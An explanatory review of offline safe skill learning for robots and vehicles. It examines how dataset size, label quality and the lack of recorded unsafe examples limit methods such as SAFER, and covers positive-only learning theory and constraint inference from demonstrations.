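# Offline safe skill learning: how dataset size, label quality and missing unsafe examples limit what is learned

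## Safe skills, recorded data and the three limits

In offline safe skill learning, an agent, usually a robot or a simulated vehicle, learns reusable pieces of behaviour from recorded data and must then use them without breaking a safety constraint. This is a type of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that trains a policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) to collect as much reward as possible. The data come from an offline dataset, a fixed record of past behaviour that the agent cannot add to.

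Reinforcement learning ordinarily proceeds by trial and error, and errors by a car in traffic or a robot arm beside a person can be dangerous. A robot that learns this way in the real world needs human supervision, safety checks and resets, as Ajay, Kumar and colleagues noted in *OPAL* (2020). Large logs of human driving, however, may already exist. Learning from such logs avoids danger during training, so only the finished policy needs a safety guarantee, as Zheng, Li and colleagues pointed out in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024).

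Another reason to rely on recorded data is that people often cannot write the safety rule down. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that may drop a sponge on the stove but not a cast-iron pot. Nobody can list every way of mishandling a pot or a knife. It is easier to label recorded behaviour as safe or unsafe and let the learner infer the rule, but then the learner has only those labelled recordings to show what "unsafe" means.

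### Skills and skill priors

The dataset consists of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states (what the agent observes, such as a camera image or its own speed) and the actions the agent took in them. A skill, or primitive, is a reusable piece of behaviour that a higher-level policy can use. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020) defines a skill as *H* consecutive actions, with *H* fixed in advance. One neural network, the encoder, compresses each sequence of *H* recorded actions into a short vector *z*, and a second, the decoder, turns *z* back into actions. The high-level policy then chooses a *z* every *H* steps instead of an action at every step.

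A rich dataset yields so many skills that an agent trying them at random wastes most of its time. A skill prior, which is a generative model trained on recorded behaviour, narrows the options by turning a high-level choice into actions that are likely in the current state. For example, when a robot's hand is already on a kettle, lifting is a more promising skill to try than sweeping.

Safe skill learning grew out of three methods of this kind, all from 2020:

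- PARROT, by Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Parrot*, learns from successful trials on many earlier tasks a mapping from a random vector and the current image to a single useful action.
- SPiRL, the method of Pertsch and colleagues, learns the *H*-step skills together with a prior over which of them suit the current state.
- OPAL extracts primitives from unlabelled trajectories and trains a high-level policy to pick a new one every few steps.

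*Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration* (Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues, 2024) classes all three as methods that copy pieces of trajectories. None of them uses a cost signal, so they copy reckless manoeuvres in the training data just as they copy careful ones. PARROT's mapping is also invertible, which means that every action the robot can perform has a *z* that produces it. Singh and colleagues count this as a strength because the agent can still try behaviour that nobody recorded, but it also means that the prior makes some actions likely and rules none out, including unsafe ones. SAFER added labelled unsafe behaviour to a prior of this type, and *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) adds a risk predictor to SPiRL's skill model.

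In this literature, "offline" can refer to only part of the training. In PARROT, SPiRL, SAFER and Zhang and Guo's method, only the skills (and any risk model) are initially learned from recorded data. The high-level policy then learns its task through live practice, which takes place in a simulator in the safety experiments. In its main setting, OPAL trains both the skills and the high-level policy on the same fixed data.

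### A budget for harm, or a rule for every step

Researchers mostly define "safe" using the constrained Markov decision process, a model that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take from Altman (1999). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. Each step also has a reward *r* and a separate, non-negative cost *c*. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 if the step breaks the safety constraint (a violation) and 0 otherwise. The dataset records each step's cost as a cost label.

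The most common constraint limits the expected total cost:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le \kappa$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\kappa$ is the cost budget, the acceptable total cost per trajectory. Many papers also discount later steps, but the idea is the same. The expectation is the important symbol because it averages over runs, so a policy can meet the budget even if some runs far exceed it. For example, if the budget is 10 and each violating step costs 1, a policy that drives nine runs without a violation and commits 100 violations in the tenth meets the budget exactly.

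Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one violation in a run cannot exceed the expected number of violating steps. A budget of 0.01 for that number therefore limits the probability of a violation in any run to at most 1%, while a budget of 10 guarantees nothing about a single run.

The alternative to a budget is to require $c_t = 0$ at every step *t*. Zheng and colleagues call the budget a soft constraint and this rule a hard one, and reported in 2024 that every earlier offline method they knew of used soft constraints. Hard constraints have since become more common. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) repeat the objection that limits on cumulative cost do not directly guarantee safety throughout a trajectory, and they require zero violations.

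Since costs cannot be negative, setting the budget to zero makes the soft constraint equivalent to the hard one. This works badly in practice because the learner can only estimate future cost, and an estimate with any error is seldom exactly zero. Zheng and colleagues found that the condition therefore leaves too few policies to choose from.

SAFER uses a third kind of constraint, which requires the chance of a violation in each state to stay below a tolerance $\epsilon$. This is weaker than a rule that must hold at every step, because small chances add up. If the chance is 1% per step and the steps are independent, a run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one violation.

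### States that are safe and already lost

Requiring safety at every step is difficult because some states are still safe but lead to a violation whatever the agent does. A budget for total violations can hide this difficulty.

A car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall, has no room to steer, and can brake at 5 m/s² at most. It needs $v^2/2a = 10^2/(2 \times 5) = 10$ m to stop. At 12 m from the wall, the driver can still avoid the crash with 2 m to spare. At 8 m, the car has hit nothing and its cost so far is zero, but even under full braking it will hit the wall 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s. A recorder that takes ten samples a second would log eleven more steps without a violation before the impact.

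The car at 12 m is in a feasible state, one from which some course of action avoids every future violation. The car at 8 m is in a safe-but-infeasible state: no violation yet, and no way to avoid one. If $h(s) > 0$ marks a violation in state *s*, the feasible states form the set

$$S_f^* = \{\, s : \text{some policy keeps } h(s_t) \le 0 \text{ for all } t \text{ when it starts from } s \,\}$$

Speed belongs to the state as much as position does. At the same 8 m, a car doing 8.9 m/s can just stop.

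Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, describe the same situation with a pedestrian instead of the wall and call such states "irrecoverable". They assume that once the agent enters an irrecoverable state, a violation must follow within a fixed number of steps. This is reasonable for the car. It takes two seconds to stop from 10 m/s, so an agent that looks two seconds ahead can foresee any collision it can still prevent.

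Wang and Zhang show how to find the feasible states by elimination. Their procedure starts with all states that contain no violation, removes every state from which no action leads back into the set, and repeats the removal on the smaller set. For the car, early passes remove states an instant before impact, and later passes move the boundary back until, at 10 m/s, it lies 10 m from the wall. Because the procedure needs violations to start from, it removes nothing on any pass if the dataset contains none, and the state at 8 m stays in the set.

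Such datasets arise easily. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person stopping the robot whenever it comes close to an obstacle. The last recorded state contains no violation, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle if nobody had intervened. A learner that treats every step without a violation as equally safe will mistake that state for a good one.

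### Copying, coverage and distribution shift

The simplest way to use an offline dataset is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions. Training raises the probability that the policy picks the recorded action in each recorded state. Behaviour cloning needs no rewards or cost labels, but it cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones, so designers often filter the data first. For example, Wang and Zhang clone only trajectories with high return and low cost.

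A cloned policy is never an exact copy, and small differences can take it to states that are not in the dataset. Suppose that every recorded driver approached the wall at 10 m/s and began to brake at 12 m. A cloned policy that brakes 0.4 seconds late is at 8 m when it starts. That state is outside both the feasible states and the data, since no recorded driver was that close at that speed. The difference between the situations in the dataset and those met in use is called distribution shift. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial and review, treats it as the key challenge of the field and attributes it to differences between the learned policy and the one that collected the data. A related term, coverage, is how far the dataset includes the states and actions that the learned policy will meet.

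The problem is worse for methods that go beyond copying. They estimate the future safety violations from each action and prefer actions with low estimates. For an action that nobody recorded, the estimate is a guess, and some guesses are far too low. A search for the safest action tends to pick the actions with these low guesses, which Zheng and colleagues identify as a source of severe underestimation. An offline learner can't try the action, see the crash and correct the estimate, as a learner with live access would.

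The usual remedy keeps the policy near the record. In the formulation given by *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), the learner maximises reward under two limits, the cost budget and a cap on how far the policy may diverge from the recorded behaviour:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the unknown policy that produced the data, *D* measures the difference between the two policies, and $\epsilon$ here is the permitted difference. Skills can serve the same purpose less directly. A high-level policy that can only choose among OPAL's primitives stays close to what the recorded agents did, because the primitives come from them. Either way the protection is only as good as the record, and the standard setting assumes a dataset with both safe and unsafe trajectories in it. Staying close to an unsafe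 driver is no help.

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from DSRL, a public collection of datasets and tasks for offline safe reinforcement learning that Liu, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Its 38 simulated tasks range from robot control to driving. The cost score is essentially a policy's total cost divided by the budget, so a score below 1 means that the policy stayed within budget on average, though individual runs may still have contained violations. Wang and Zhang's method aims for zero violations, but they also report success on their 17 DSRL tasks as meeting an average cost limit.

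### The three limits

In SAFER's limitations section, Slack and colleagues describe three ways the dataset can limit what the method learns. In some settings, nobody can collect enough data to learn useful primitives. Poor labels could also damage the primitives, because the method relies on labels to separate safe behaviour from unsafe. The dataset may also lack unsafe examples, meaning recorded or generated steps or trajectories that contain or lead to a violation. If there are no past failures on record and nobody can simulate any, Slack and colleagues expect that SAFER may struggle to learn safety constraints that carry over to new tasks.

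They present all of this as a caution. The section gives no figure for how many trajectories are enough or how many wrong labels are too many, and they ask later researchers to benchmark how much data the method needs.

The three shortages need different remedies. More data from the same careful driving would improve how a policy handles ordinary roads, but it would still include no examples of a car at 8 m. Better labels would not add any either, because every example in such a dataset is already correctly labelled "no violation". A policy trained on a dataset full of crashes would still learn the wrong behaviour if the labels mark only the moment of impact and the learner treats the second before it as safe driving.

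The lack of unsafe examples is the hardest of the three limits to fix by collecting more data, because the danger of collecting such examples is often the reason for learning offline. Xue and colleagues note that gathering many unsafe samples is impractical in driving or robotic manipulation, since each one may damage the agent or its surroundings. Zhang and Guo observe that demonstrations contain very few violations, because they come from human experts or from agents already trained to be safe.

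## Training skills on labelled safe and unsafe behaviour

SAFER is a good starting point because the three limits should have little effect on it. Slack and colleagues trained it in a simulator on a large offline dataset. Every step had a safety label, and the data included violations as well as safe behaviour. They built SAFER after finding a fault in skill priors that learn only from good behaviour.

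### Why good examples alone can mislead a skill prior

PARROT's mapping from a random vector *z* to an action *a* is a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that reshapes a simple bell curve into the distribution of the recorded actions. Since the network also runs backwards, one can take any action, recover its *z*, and compute exactly how likely the prior makes that action in state *s*:

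$$\log p(a \mid s) = \log p_Z(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f^{-1}(a; s)}{\partial a}\right|, \qquad z = f^{-1}(a; s)$$

Here $f$ is the flow and $p_Z$ is the bell curve, which is highest at $z = 0$. The second term corrects for stretching. Where the flow spreads a small range of $z$ over a wide range of actions, each of those actions becomes less likely.

Training raises the likelihood the model assigns to the recorded actions, so a designer who wants safe skills will leave out the unsafe recordings. The model then never trains on an unsafe action. Because probabilities must add up to one, making some actions more likely makes others less likely, but nothing in the training ensures that those others are the unsafe ones. Slack and colleagues cite earlier findings that deep generative models handle unfamiliar inputs badly and sometimes assign them a higher likelihood than the data they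 were trained on.

They checked this on held-out data from one simulated grasping task. For each of several thresholds, they took the state-action pairs whose likelihood under the prior exceeded it and counted how many were unsafe. PARROT, which had learned only from safe and successful behaviour, gave high likelihoods to unsafe pairs, while SAFER gave them much lower ones. The axis of their plot is marked from 30% to 50% unsafe, so the two methods differ in degree.

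Singh and colleagues had worried about the opposite problem, that an action missing from the training data would become so improbable that the agent could hardly ever try it. They found that a prior trained only on grasping did badly on tasks that involve putting an object down, probably because its training data had no examples of the gripper opening. The two findings are compatible if an action's likelihood depends mostly on how closely it resembles the recorded ones. Opening the gripper is unlike anything in a dataset of grasps, but many dangerous actions are very similar to safe ones. For example, a grasp that brushes the side of a box differs from a clean one by perhaps a centimetre.

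### The safety variable and the contrastive objective

SAFER keeps PARROT's flow and makes two changes. The first is an extra input, the safety variable, which Slack and colleagues write as *c* (unrelated to the cost $c_t$ in the earlier formulas). It is a short vector meant to hold what the agent needs to know about nearby danger but cannot see in the current state. For example, a kitchen robot might need to remember where a person or a pet was standing. In the grasping tasks, the state is a small camera image, and earlier images may show an obstacle that the current one doesn't.

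The variable *c* is unlabelled, so a second network infers it from a sliding window of recent states, written $\Lambda$, which has length 16 in the final model. The network outputs a bell curve over possible values of *c*, with eight components. SAFER samples *c* from this curve during training and uses the mean when the robot acts. The flow then computes the action from all three inputs, $a = f(z; s, c)$. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024), a survey, classes the result as a variational autoencoder, the encoder-decoder design that SPiRL also uses, with a flow as the decoder.

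The second change is to the training objective, which now includes unsafe actions:

$$\max_{\rho,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim q_\rho(\cdot \mid \Lambda)}\Big[\log p_\phi(a \mid s, c) - \lambda \log p_\phi(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, c)\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\rho(c \mid \Lambda)\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ and $\rho$ are the weights of the flow and of the network that infers *c*. The first term rewards the networks for making recorded safe actions likely, as in PARROT. The second penalises them for making recorded unsafe actions likely, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Because both terms depend on *c*, the networks can score well by encoding in *c* whatever helps distinguish safe from unsafe actions. The last term measures how far the inferred distribution over *c* is from a fixed reference distribution $p(c)$, and it stops *c* from encoding every detail of the window.

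Slack and colleagues first wrote the safety requirement as a constraint that, over the possible values of *c*, an unsafe action should seldom have a likelihood above some threshold. That problem is hard to optimise, so they derived the penalty as an easier substitute. The penalty favours low likelihoods for the recorded unsafe actions but sets no upper limit on them.

Slack and colleagues tried only two values for the weight $\lambda$, 0.0001 and 0.00001. Even at the larger value, the log-likelihood of an unsafe action has to fall by 10,000 to count as much as a rise of 1 for a safe action. They don't explain the choice, but the reason may be that the logarithm of a likelihood falls without limit as the likelihood approaches zero. With a large $\lambda$, the networks could therefore keep improving their score by making unsafe actions ever less likely, rather than making safe actions more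 likely. Training sometimes diverged with Adam, a standard optimiser, and it diverged quickly when Slack and colleagues dropped the last term and treated *c* as an ordinary vector.

The objective also depends on what the label marks. In the grasping tasks, a step is labelled unsafe if the arm touches the box. The step just before contact is labelled safe, and if the robot went on to complete the grasp, training may raise that step's likelihood. This may matter little for a slow arm, because it can usually still stop. But the car that is 8 m from the wall would learn to drive into the last eleven steps before a crash, because those steps are labelled safe.

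### The bound on latent actions and its guarantee

Even a perfectly trained flow can produce any action, given the right *z*. A high-level policy that searches for reward can therefore choose extreme values of *z*, far from anything in the data. *Let Offline RL Flow* (2022), which trains a policy on top of a similar flow, reports this behaviour in preliminary experiments and avoids it by confining *z* to a fixed interval. SAFER also confines *z*, requiring each component to lie between $-\eta$ and $\eta$, but it uses the safety labels to set $\eta$.

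Slack and colleagues argue that a suitable $\eta$ makes every policy built on the prior safe. They need two assumptions:

1. In every state there is at least one safe action.
2. Training has reached the optimum of the objective, and at that optimum every safe action is far more likely than every unsafe one, in every state and for every value of *c*.

The argument is that values of *z* near zero are the most likely, and unsafe actions are much less likely than safe ones, so their *z* must lie farther from zero. Some $\eta$ would therefore separate the two groups, and a policy that keeps *z* within this bound would never commit a violation.

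The first assumption, that every state offers a safe action, is a strong one. It implies that an agent can keep choosing safe actions forever, which rules out safe-but-infeasible states. The assumption fails for a car about to hit a wall, when braking, steering and accelerating all lead to a crash. It is more plausible for a slow robot arm beside a fixed box.

The second assumption includes most of what a designer would want to prove. It covers all states, including unrecorded ones, where the argument about unfamiliar inputs that motivated SAFER is a reason to doubt it. A finite dataset can show the much weaker result that the prior ranks the labelled actions correctly.

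The argument also leaves out the stretching term in the likelihood formula. Suppose an arm can pass an obstacle on the left or right, and the recorded actions form two equal clusters with a gap between them. To turn a single bell curve into two clusters, the flow must stretch a narrow range of *z* across the gap, and by symmetry that range lies around $z = 0$. The flow then correctly gives a very low likelihood to the action that goes straight into the obstacle, but that action's *z* is at the centre of the permitted interval, so no $\eta$ can exclude it.

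For example, the bell curve has height 0.40 at $z = 0$ and 0.054 at $z = 2$. If the flow stretches by a factor of 10 at the first point and compresses by a factor of 10 at the second, the likelihoods of the two actions are $0.40/10 = 0.04$ and $0.054 \times 10 = 0.54$. The action whose *z* is farther from the centre is then more than 13 times as likely. The safety variable *c* could help here, for instance if the flow used *c* to determine which side to take, but the proof doesn't require it to.

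Slack and colleagues fit $\eta$ to the labelled data. They start with a wide interval, run the flow backwards to find the *z* of each recorded action, and keep the actions that fall inside the interval. From these they draw a sample in which unsafe actions make up no more than a chosen share, and set $\eta$ to the largest component of *z* in the sample. They repeat this until unsafe actions make up no more than that share of all the actions inside the interval. They expect the result to carry over to new situations if the dataset is diverse enough to cover most of what the agent will meet, so the method needs good coverage as well as good labels.

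The share also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe steps in the data. If only 5% of the labelled steps were unsafe, an interval of any width would probably satisfy a 15% cap, so the fit would not restrict anything.

To test the caps, Slack and colleagues fitted intervals for 0%, 15%, 30% and 45%, picked random values of *z* inside them on the evaluation tasks, and counted the unsafe actions. The caps were well calibrated for these random choices, but a trained policy doesn't choose at random. If 15% of the actions in an interval are unsafe and some of them earn reward quickly, a policy may pick those repeatedly. Only the 0% cap corresponds to the guarantee, and Slack and colleagues used 15% in their main experiments. On the task where they varied the cap, a very tight interval gave few violations but little success, because the robot could no longer explore enough to solve the task.

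### The grasping experiments

The tasks imitate the board game Operation, in which a player lifts small objects out of holes without touching the sides. Slack and colleagues built 40 of them in a physics simulator, each with a different object and a container to fit it. The robot, an arm with a gripper, receives a 48 × 48 pixel image. It succeeds when it lifts the object out, and each time the arm touches the container counts as a violation.

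A scripted controller collected the data by steering the gripper towards the object, with random noise added for variety. Every step has one label for contact and another for whether it belongs to a successful trajectory. A simulator can register contact exactly, so these labels are probably far more accurate than those people would produce by watching a robot.

The size of SAFER's dataset is unclear. Slack and colleagues write that for each task they collected trajectories "with a total of 1,000,000 steps". If that means a million steps per task, the dataset has 40 million. If it means a million in all, each task contributed about 25,000. PARROT's original dataset had 1.25 million steps altogether, which makes the smaller reading plausible but not certain. The two readings differ by a factor of 40, which limits SAFER's use as a guide to how much data to collect.

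They evaluated SAFER on six of the harder tasks but write that they collected training data from all 40, so the prior seems to have already learned from those six. If so, the results show how well SAFER speeds up learning on familiar tasks, but are weaker evidence for new ones.

On each of the six tasks, a high-level policy then learned by trial and error for 50,000 steps, using SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It received a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 1 for every step before that, but no signal about safety. The comparison included PARROT, "contextual PARROT" (SAFER without the penalty on unsafe actions), and SAC without skills. The violations below are totals over the 50,000 steps, given as mean ± standard deviation.

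| Task | Success, SAFER | Success, PARROT | Violations, SAFER | Violations, PARROT | Violations, contextual PARROT | Violations, SAC alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 0.0% | 610 ± 184 | 6,332 ± 3,026 | 5,929 ± 2,964 | 2,045 ± 236 |
| 2 | 87.4% | 12.8% | 51 ± 61 | 307 ± 291 | 1,576 ± 1,208 | 876 ± 117 |
| 3 | 89.3% | 25.7% | 10 ± 14 | 13 ± 21 | 1,039 ± 777 | 1,055 ± 216 |
| 4 | 28.1% | 16.1% | 455 ± 470 | 541 ± 461 | 5,056 ± 1,778 | 2,736 ± 147 |
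| 5 | 54.4% | 33.9% | 1,707 ± 292 | 2,414 ± 314 | 2,796 ± 624 | 2,188 ± 405 |
| 6 | 83.3% | 6.3% | 7 ± 9 | 932 ± 844 | 2,085 ± 1,951 | 756 ± 293 |

SAFER had the highest success rate and the fewest violations on every task. Adding up the mean violations across tasks gives 2,840 for SAFER, 10,539 for PARROT and 9,656 for SAC alone. Task 1 accounts for 60% of PARROT's total, but even excluding that task, SAFER had only about half as many violations as PARROT. On Tasks 3 and 4, the two had nearly the same number of violations, and SAFER's advantage was a higher success rate.

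The results are less clear on whether a prior trained only on good behaviour is worse than no prior at all. PARROT had more violations than SAC alone on Tasks 1, 5 and 6, but on Tasks 5 and 6 the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The likelihood problem is only one possible explanation for the Task 1 result. Another is that a skill prior brings the arm to the container quickly, while SAC alone, which never succeeded on the first five tasks, may spend much of its time moving the arm through empty space, where there is nothing to touch.

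Slack and colleagues' account is also supported by the timing of PARROT's violations, which peaked early in training, when the agent still relies mostly on actions that the prior makes likely. But being near the container from the start would produce the same peak.

SAFER's record is also uneven. On Task 6 it made 7 violations in 50,000 steps, but on Task 5 it made one every 29 steps, which would be hard to accept on a physical robot working near people. The 15% cap did not prevent this because it would have allowed 7,500 violations per task, more than any method committed on any task.

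### What the comparisons isolate

Slack and colleagues also used the safety labels for PARROT, but only to filter its training data to safe steps from successful trajectories. When they added the unsafe steps from those trajectories, PARROT succeeded less often and violated the constraint more, as expected of a method that imitates all its training data. So the filter didn't put PARROT at a disadvantage. However, SAFER learned from recordings that were left out of PARROT's training, and the experiments don't include another method that could use them.

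Slack and colleagues did not compare SAFER with a simple alternative, a classifier trained on the same labels that blocks dangerous actions from PARROT. They left out existing safe reinforcement learning methods because many of these use a safety signal during practice, which SAFER does not. But they also didn't test a method they cite, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, that learns about constraints from an offline set of violations. The results therefore support using unsafe examples over discarding them, but can't show that SAFER's way of using them is the best one.

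Contextual PARROT is the cleanest comparison with SAFER, because it has the same safety variable but is never trained on unsafe actions. It had more violations than plain PARROT on five of the six tasks, and eleven times as many as SAFER on Task 4, so the extra context didn't help without unsafe examples. Slack and colleagues also trained SAFER with the penalty but without the safety variable, and its success rate on Tasks 2 and 5 never exceeded 10%. They write that the full method reached at least 60% on both, although their results table has 54.4% for Task 5. They describe the fitted bound on *z* only for SAFER, so some of the difference between SAFER and contextual PARROT could come from the bound rather than the penalty.

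A further baseline, Prior-Explore, uses the flow trained for SAFER but takes 90% of its actions at random from the prior and 10% from an ordinary SAC policy. It made between 2,240 and 6,203 violations per task, more than SAC alone on all six tasks, so random actions from the safe skill prior were evidently not very safe. Much of SAFER's good safety record must then come from the high-level policy, which learned to choose well among the skills even though its reward did not depend on contact with the container. Perhaps touching the container also makes it harder to lift the object out. If so, avoiding violations also helped the policy succeed in these tasks, and SAFER might do worse where the quickest way to finish a task is dangerous.

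None of the experiments varies the number of trajectories, the proportion of unsafe steps or the accuracy of the labels. The appendices cover technical settings, such as network size and window length, most of which made relatively little difference. SAFER might work as well with a tenth of the data, or it might fail if a few per cent of the labels were wrong.

### Later methods

SAFER appeared at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. No other group seems to have repeated the grasping experiments, and later researchers have mostly adopted parts of the idea.

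Some methods use a hand-written safety rule instead of safety labels. *SLAC* (2025) learns a set of latent actions by trial and error in simulation, then uses them to train a real robot. Its safety formula penalises large movements, abrupt changes of movement, collisions and excessive force, and is the same for all the real-robot tasks. This weakens the case for learning safety from labels where the danger is collision or excessive force. The formula doesn't help when a robot is allowed to drop a sponge but not a pot, because the same movement is harmless in one case and dangerous in the other.

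*Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a flow from the same family as SAFER's towards a stricter target, in which all permitted actions are equally likely and forbidden ones have zero probability. This target suits cases where one can determine which actions are permitted in a given state, while SAFER is for cases where only labelled examples are available.

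Newer safety guarantees rely less on the prior's likelihoods. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start from a cautious but mediocre policy, which may come from offline data or a simulator. Their agent explores using a learned dynamics model, which predicts the next state and estimates its own uncertainty, and falls back on the cautious policy when necessary. They prove that the agent stays safe throughout learning. The proof relies on the cautious policy and the model, which are easier to examine separately than a claim about every action in every state.

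The most similar later work, *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026), replaces step labels with comparisons. It assumes that annotators see pairs of short pieces of behaviour and pick the better one in each pair. Annotators want different things, such as different speeds or destinations, but all of them prefer safe behaviour to unsafe. The method infers what each annotator wants from their choices and learns a matching skill. A high-level policy then combines the skills to solve a new task whose reward ignores safety. Unlike SAFER's high-level policy, this one also learns from fixed data in the main experiments.

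On six simulated tasks, the two versions of the method had on average 2% and 3% as many violations as a policy trained on the task reward alone. They earned over 90% of the reward of a method that had access to the true safety signal. The comparisons came from the simulator's own reward function, not from a real crowd. The method has a guarantee similar to SAFER's, that any combination of skills is safe if every skill is optimal for the preferences behind it. Lin and Brown go further and bound the number of violations when the skills are not optimal.

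When Lin and Brown flipped some of the preferences at random, safety got worse but task reward hardly changed, so a designer who watched only the reward would not have noticed. Like SAFER, the method needs examples of both safe and unsafe behaviour. Lin and Brown obtained both by training one set of agents with a safety penalty and another without, which is easy in a simulator but seldom possible on a real road.

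## What safe demonstrations alone can establish

SAFER learned from recorded violations. A safe-only dataset contains only permitted states and actions, so the learner has to infer which others are forbidden.

Safe demonstrations alone are always consistent with a rule that permits everything, but a robot following that rule will eventually hit something. They also fit a rule that permits only what the demonstrations contain, which would prevent the robot from doing anything new. Many rules in between fit equally well. If the dataset leaves *N* states unvisited, any subset of them could be unsafe, which gives $2^N$ candidate rules. More safe data reduces *N*, but it can't show that any particular unvisited state is unsafe.

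Suppose every recorded driver starts braking at least 12 m from the wall. Their record is consistent with a rule against going any closer at their approach speed, but also with a road that has no wall. To choose between these explanations, the learner needs extra knowledge about either the shape of the safe region or what the drivers were trying to do.

### Learning from positive examples only

A learner given only safe demonstrations gets examples from inside an unknown region, the set of safe states, and none from outside it. If the learner guesses too large a region, it never receives an example that corrects it. Learning theorists have studied this problem in abstract form since the 1960s.

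The standard method is the closure rule. The designer fixes a class of possible safe regions in advance, and the learner accepts a point only if it lies in every region of the class that contains all the examples. If the class is upright rectangles, the accepted region is the smallest upright rectangle containing all the examples. If the true region belongs to the class, the closure rule may reject safe points but never accepts unsafe ones.

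For example, suppose the learner knows that the car's feasible states have the form $d \ge v^2/(2a)$, where *d* is the distance to the wall and *v* the speed, but doesn't know the braking limit *a*. One recorded stop from 10 m/s within 12 m shows that *a* is at least 4.17 m/s². The closure rule then accepts 12 m at that speed and rejects anything shorter, although the true minimum is 10 m. A record of harder braking would bring the estimate closer to 10 m, but no accurate record could bring it below 10 m.

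*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) restates the general condition for learning from positive examples alone, which Gereb-Graus found in 1989. A class of regions is learnable this way exactly when the set of all finite intersections of those regions has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class can divide into "inside" and "outside" in every possible way. Upright rectangles in the plane meet the condition because their intersections are also upright rectangles, which can't divide any set of five points in every possible way.

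Natarajan showed in 1987 that half-planes, which correspond to rules such as "stay on this side of the line", can't be learned from positive examples alone, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts. For example, if 1,000 points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other 999. Suppose the learner sees ten of these points, all safe. If all 1,000 are safe, a good learner must accept nearly all of the 990 unseen points. If one unseen point is unsafe and the robot spends half its time there, a good learner must reject that point. The safe examples look almost the same in both cases, so no learner can do well in both.

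The same limit applies to any class that includes half-planes, which covers practically every neural network. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) proves that the impossibility holds even when safe points make up a guaranteed fraction of all points.

The positive results also assume that the examples are drawn at random from the safe part of the distribution the learner will face later, which is not true under distribution shift.

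The closure rule often outputs a region outside the original class. Ben-David and colleagues found the exact condition for learning when the output must belong to that class. They also proved that for some classes a randomised method succeeds where every deterministic one fails. In ordinary learning from positive and negative examples, any rule in a learnable class that fits enough data is good enough, but a good fit guarantees much less when all the examples are positive.

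Information beyond safe demonstrations can help. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) cites lower bounds showing that, for some classes, no number of positive examples can replace unlabelled ones. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) proves that learning becomes strictly easier when the learner can query whether a point of its choice is inside the region. An offline learner can't make such queries, but it may have information about the demonstrators' goals.

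### Detours as evidence

If a driver who wants to arrive quickly goes around a field instead of straight across it, something probably rules out the straight route. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this inference into an algorithm. It needs to know the cost that the demonstrator was minimising, such as time or distance, as well as the start, the goal, the limits on the controls and how the system moves. If $\xi^*$ is the demonstrator's route, $\xi$ is any other route that meets these known conditions, and $C$ is the travel cost (not a safety cost), then

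$$C(\xi) < C(\xi^*) \;\Rightarrow\; \xi \text{ contains at least one unsafe state}$$

If a route $\xi$ scores better than the demonstrated route on the demonstrator's objective, it must pass through an unsafe state, because an optimal demonstrator would otherwise have taken it. The algorithm samples such routes and searches for unsafe sets that contain at least one state from each sampled route and no demonstrated states.

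The paper's smallest example is a 5 by 5 grid. The agent can move in eight directions and takes the shortest route that avoids a U-shaped forbidden area. Each of the 25 cells is either safe or unsafe, so there are $2^{25}$, or about 33.6 million, candidate unsafe sets at the start.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the safe routes | Sets that also fit the inferred unsafe routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
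| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The middle column follows from counting cells. Each newly visited cell must be safe, which halves the number of candidates. After four demonstrations, 256 (or $2^8$) candidates remain, so the demonstrations have visited 17 cells and left eight unvisited. Safe routes alone give no further information about those eight.

The right-hand column adds the shorter routes. A shorter route excludes more candidates when fewer of its cells are in doubt. If three are in doubt, it excludes only the case in which all three are safe, one of eight combinations. If only one is in doubt, that cell must be unsafe, which excludes half the candidates. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample small changes to a demonstration, moving only a few points at a time. The third and fourth demonstrations each cut both columns by a factor of four, which suggests that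 each added two safe cells but no informative new shorter routes.

Three candidates remain because every shorter route that passes through one of two particular cells also passes through the other. At least one of the two must be unsafe, but no task on this grid can show whether it is the first, the second, or both. The other six unvisited cells are unsafe in all three candidates.

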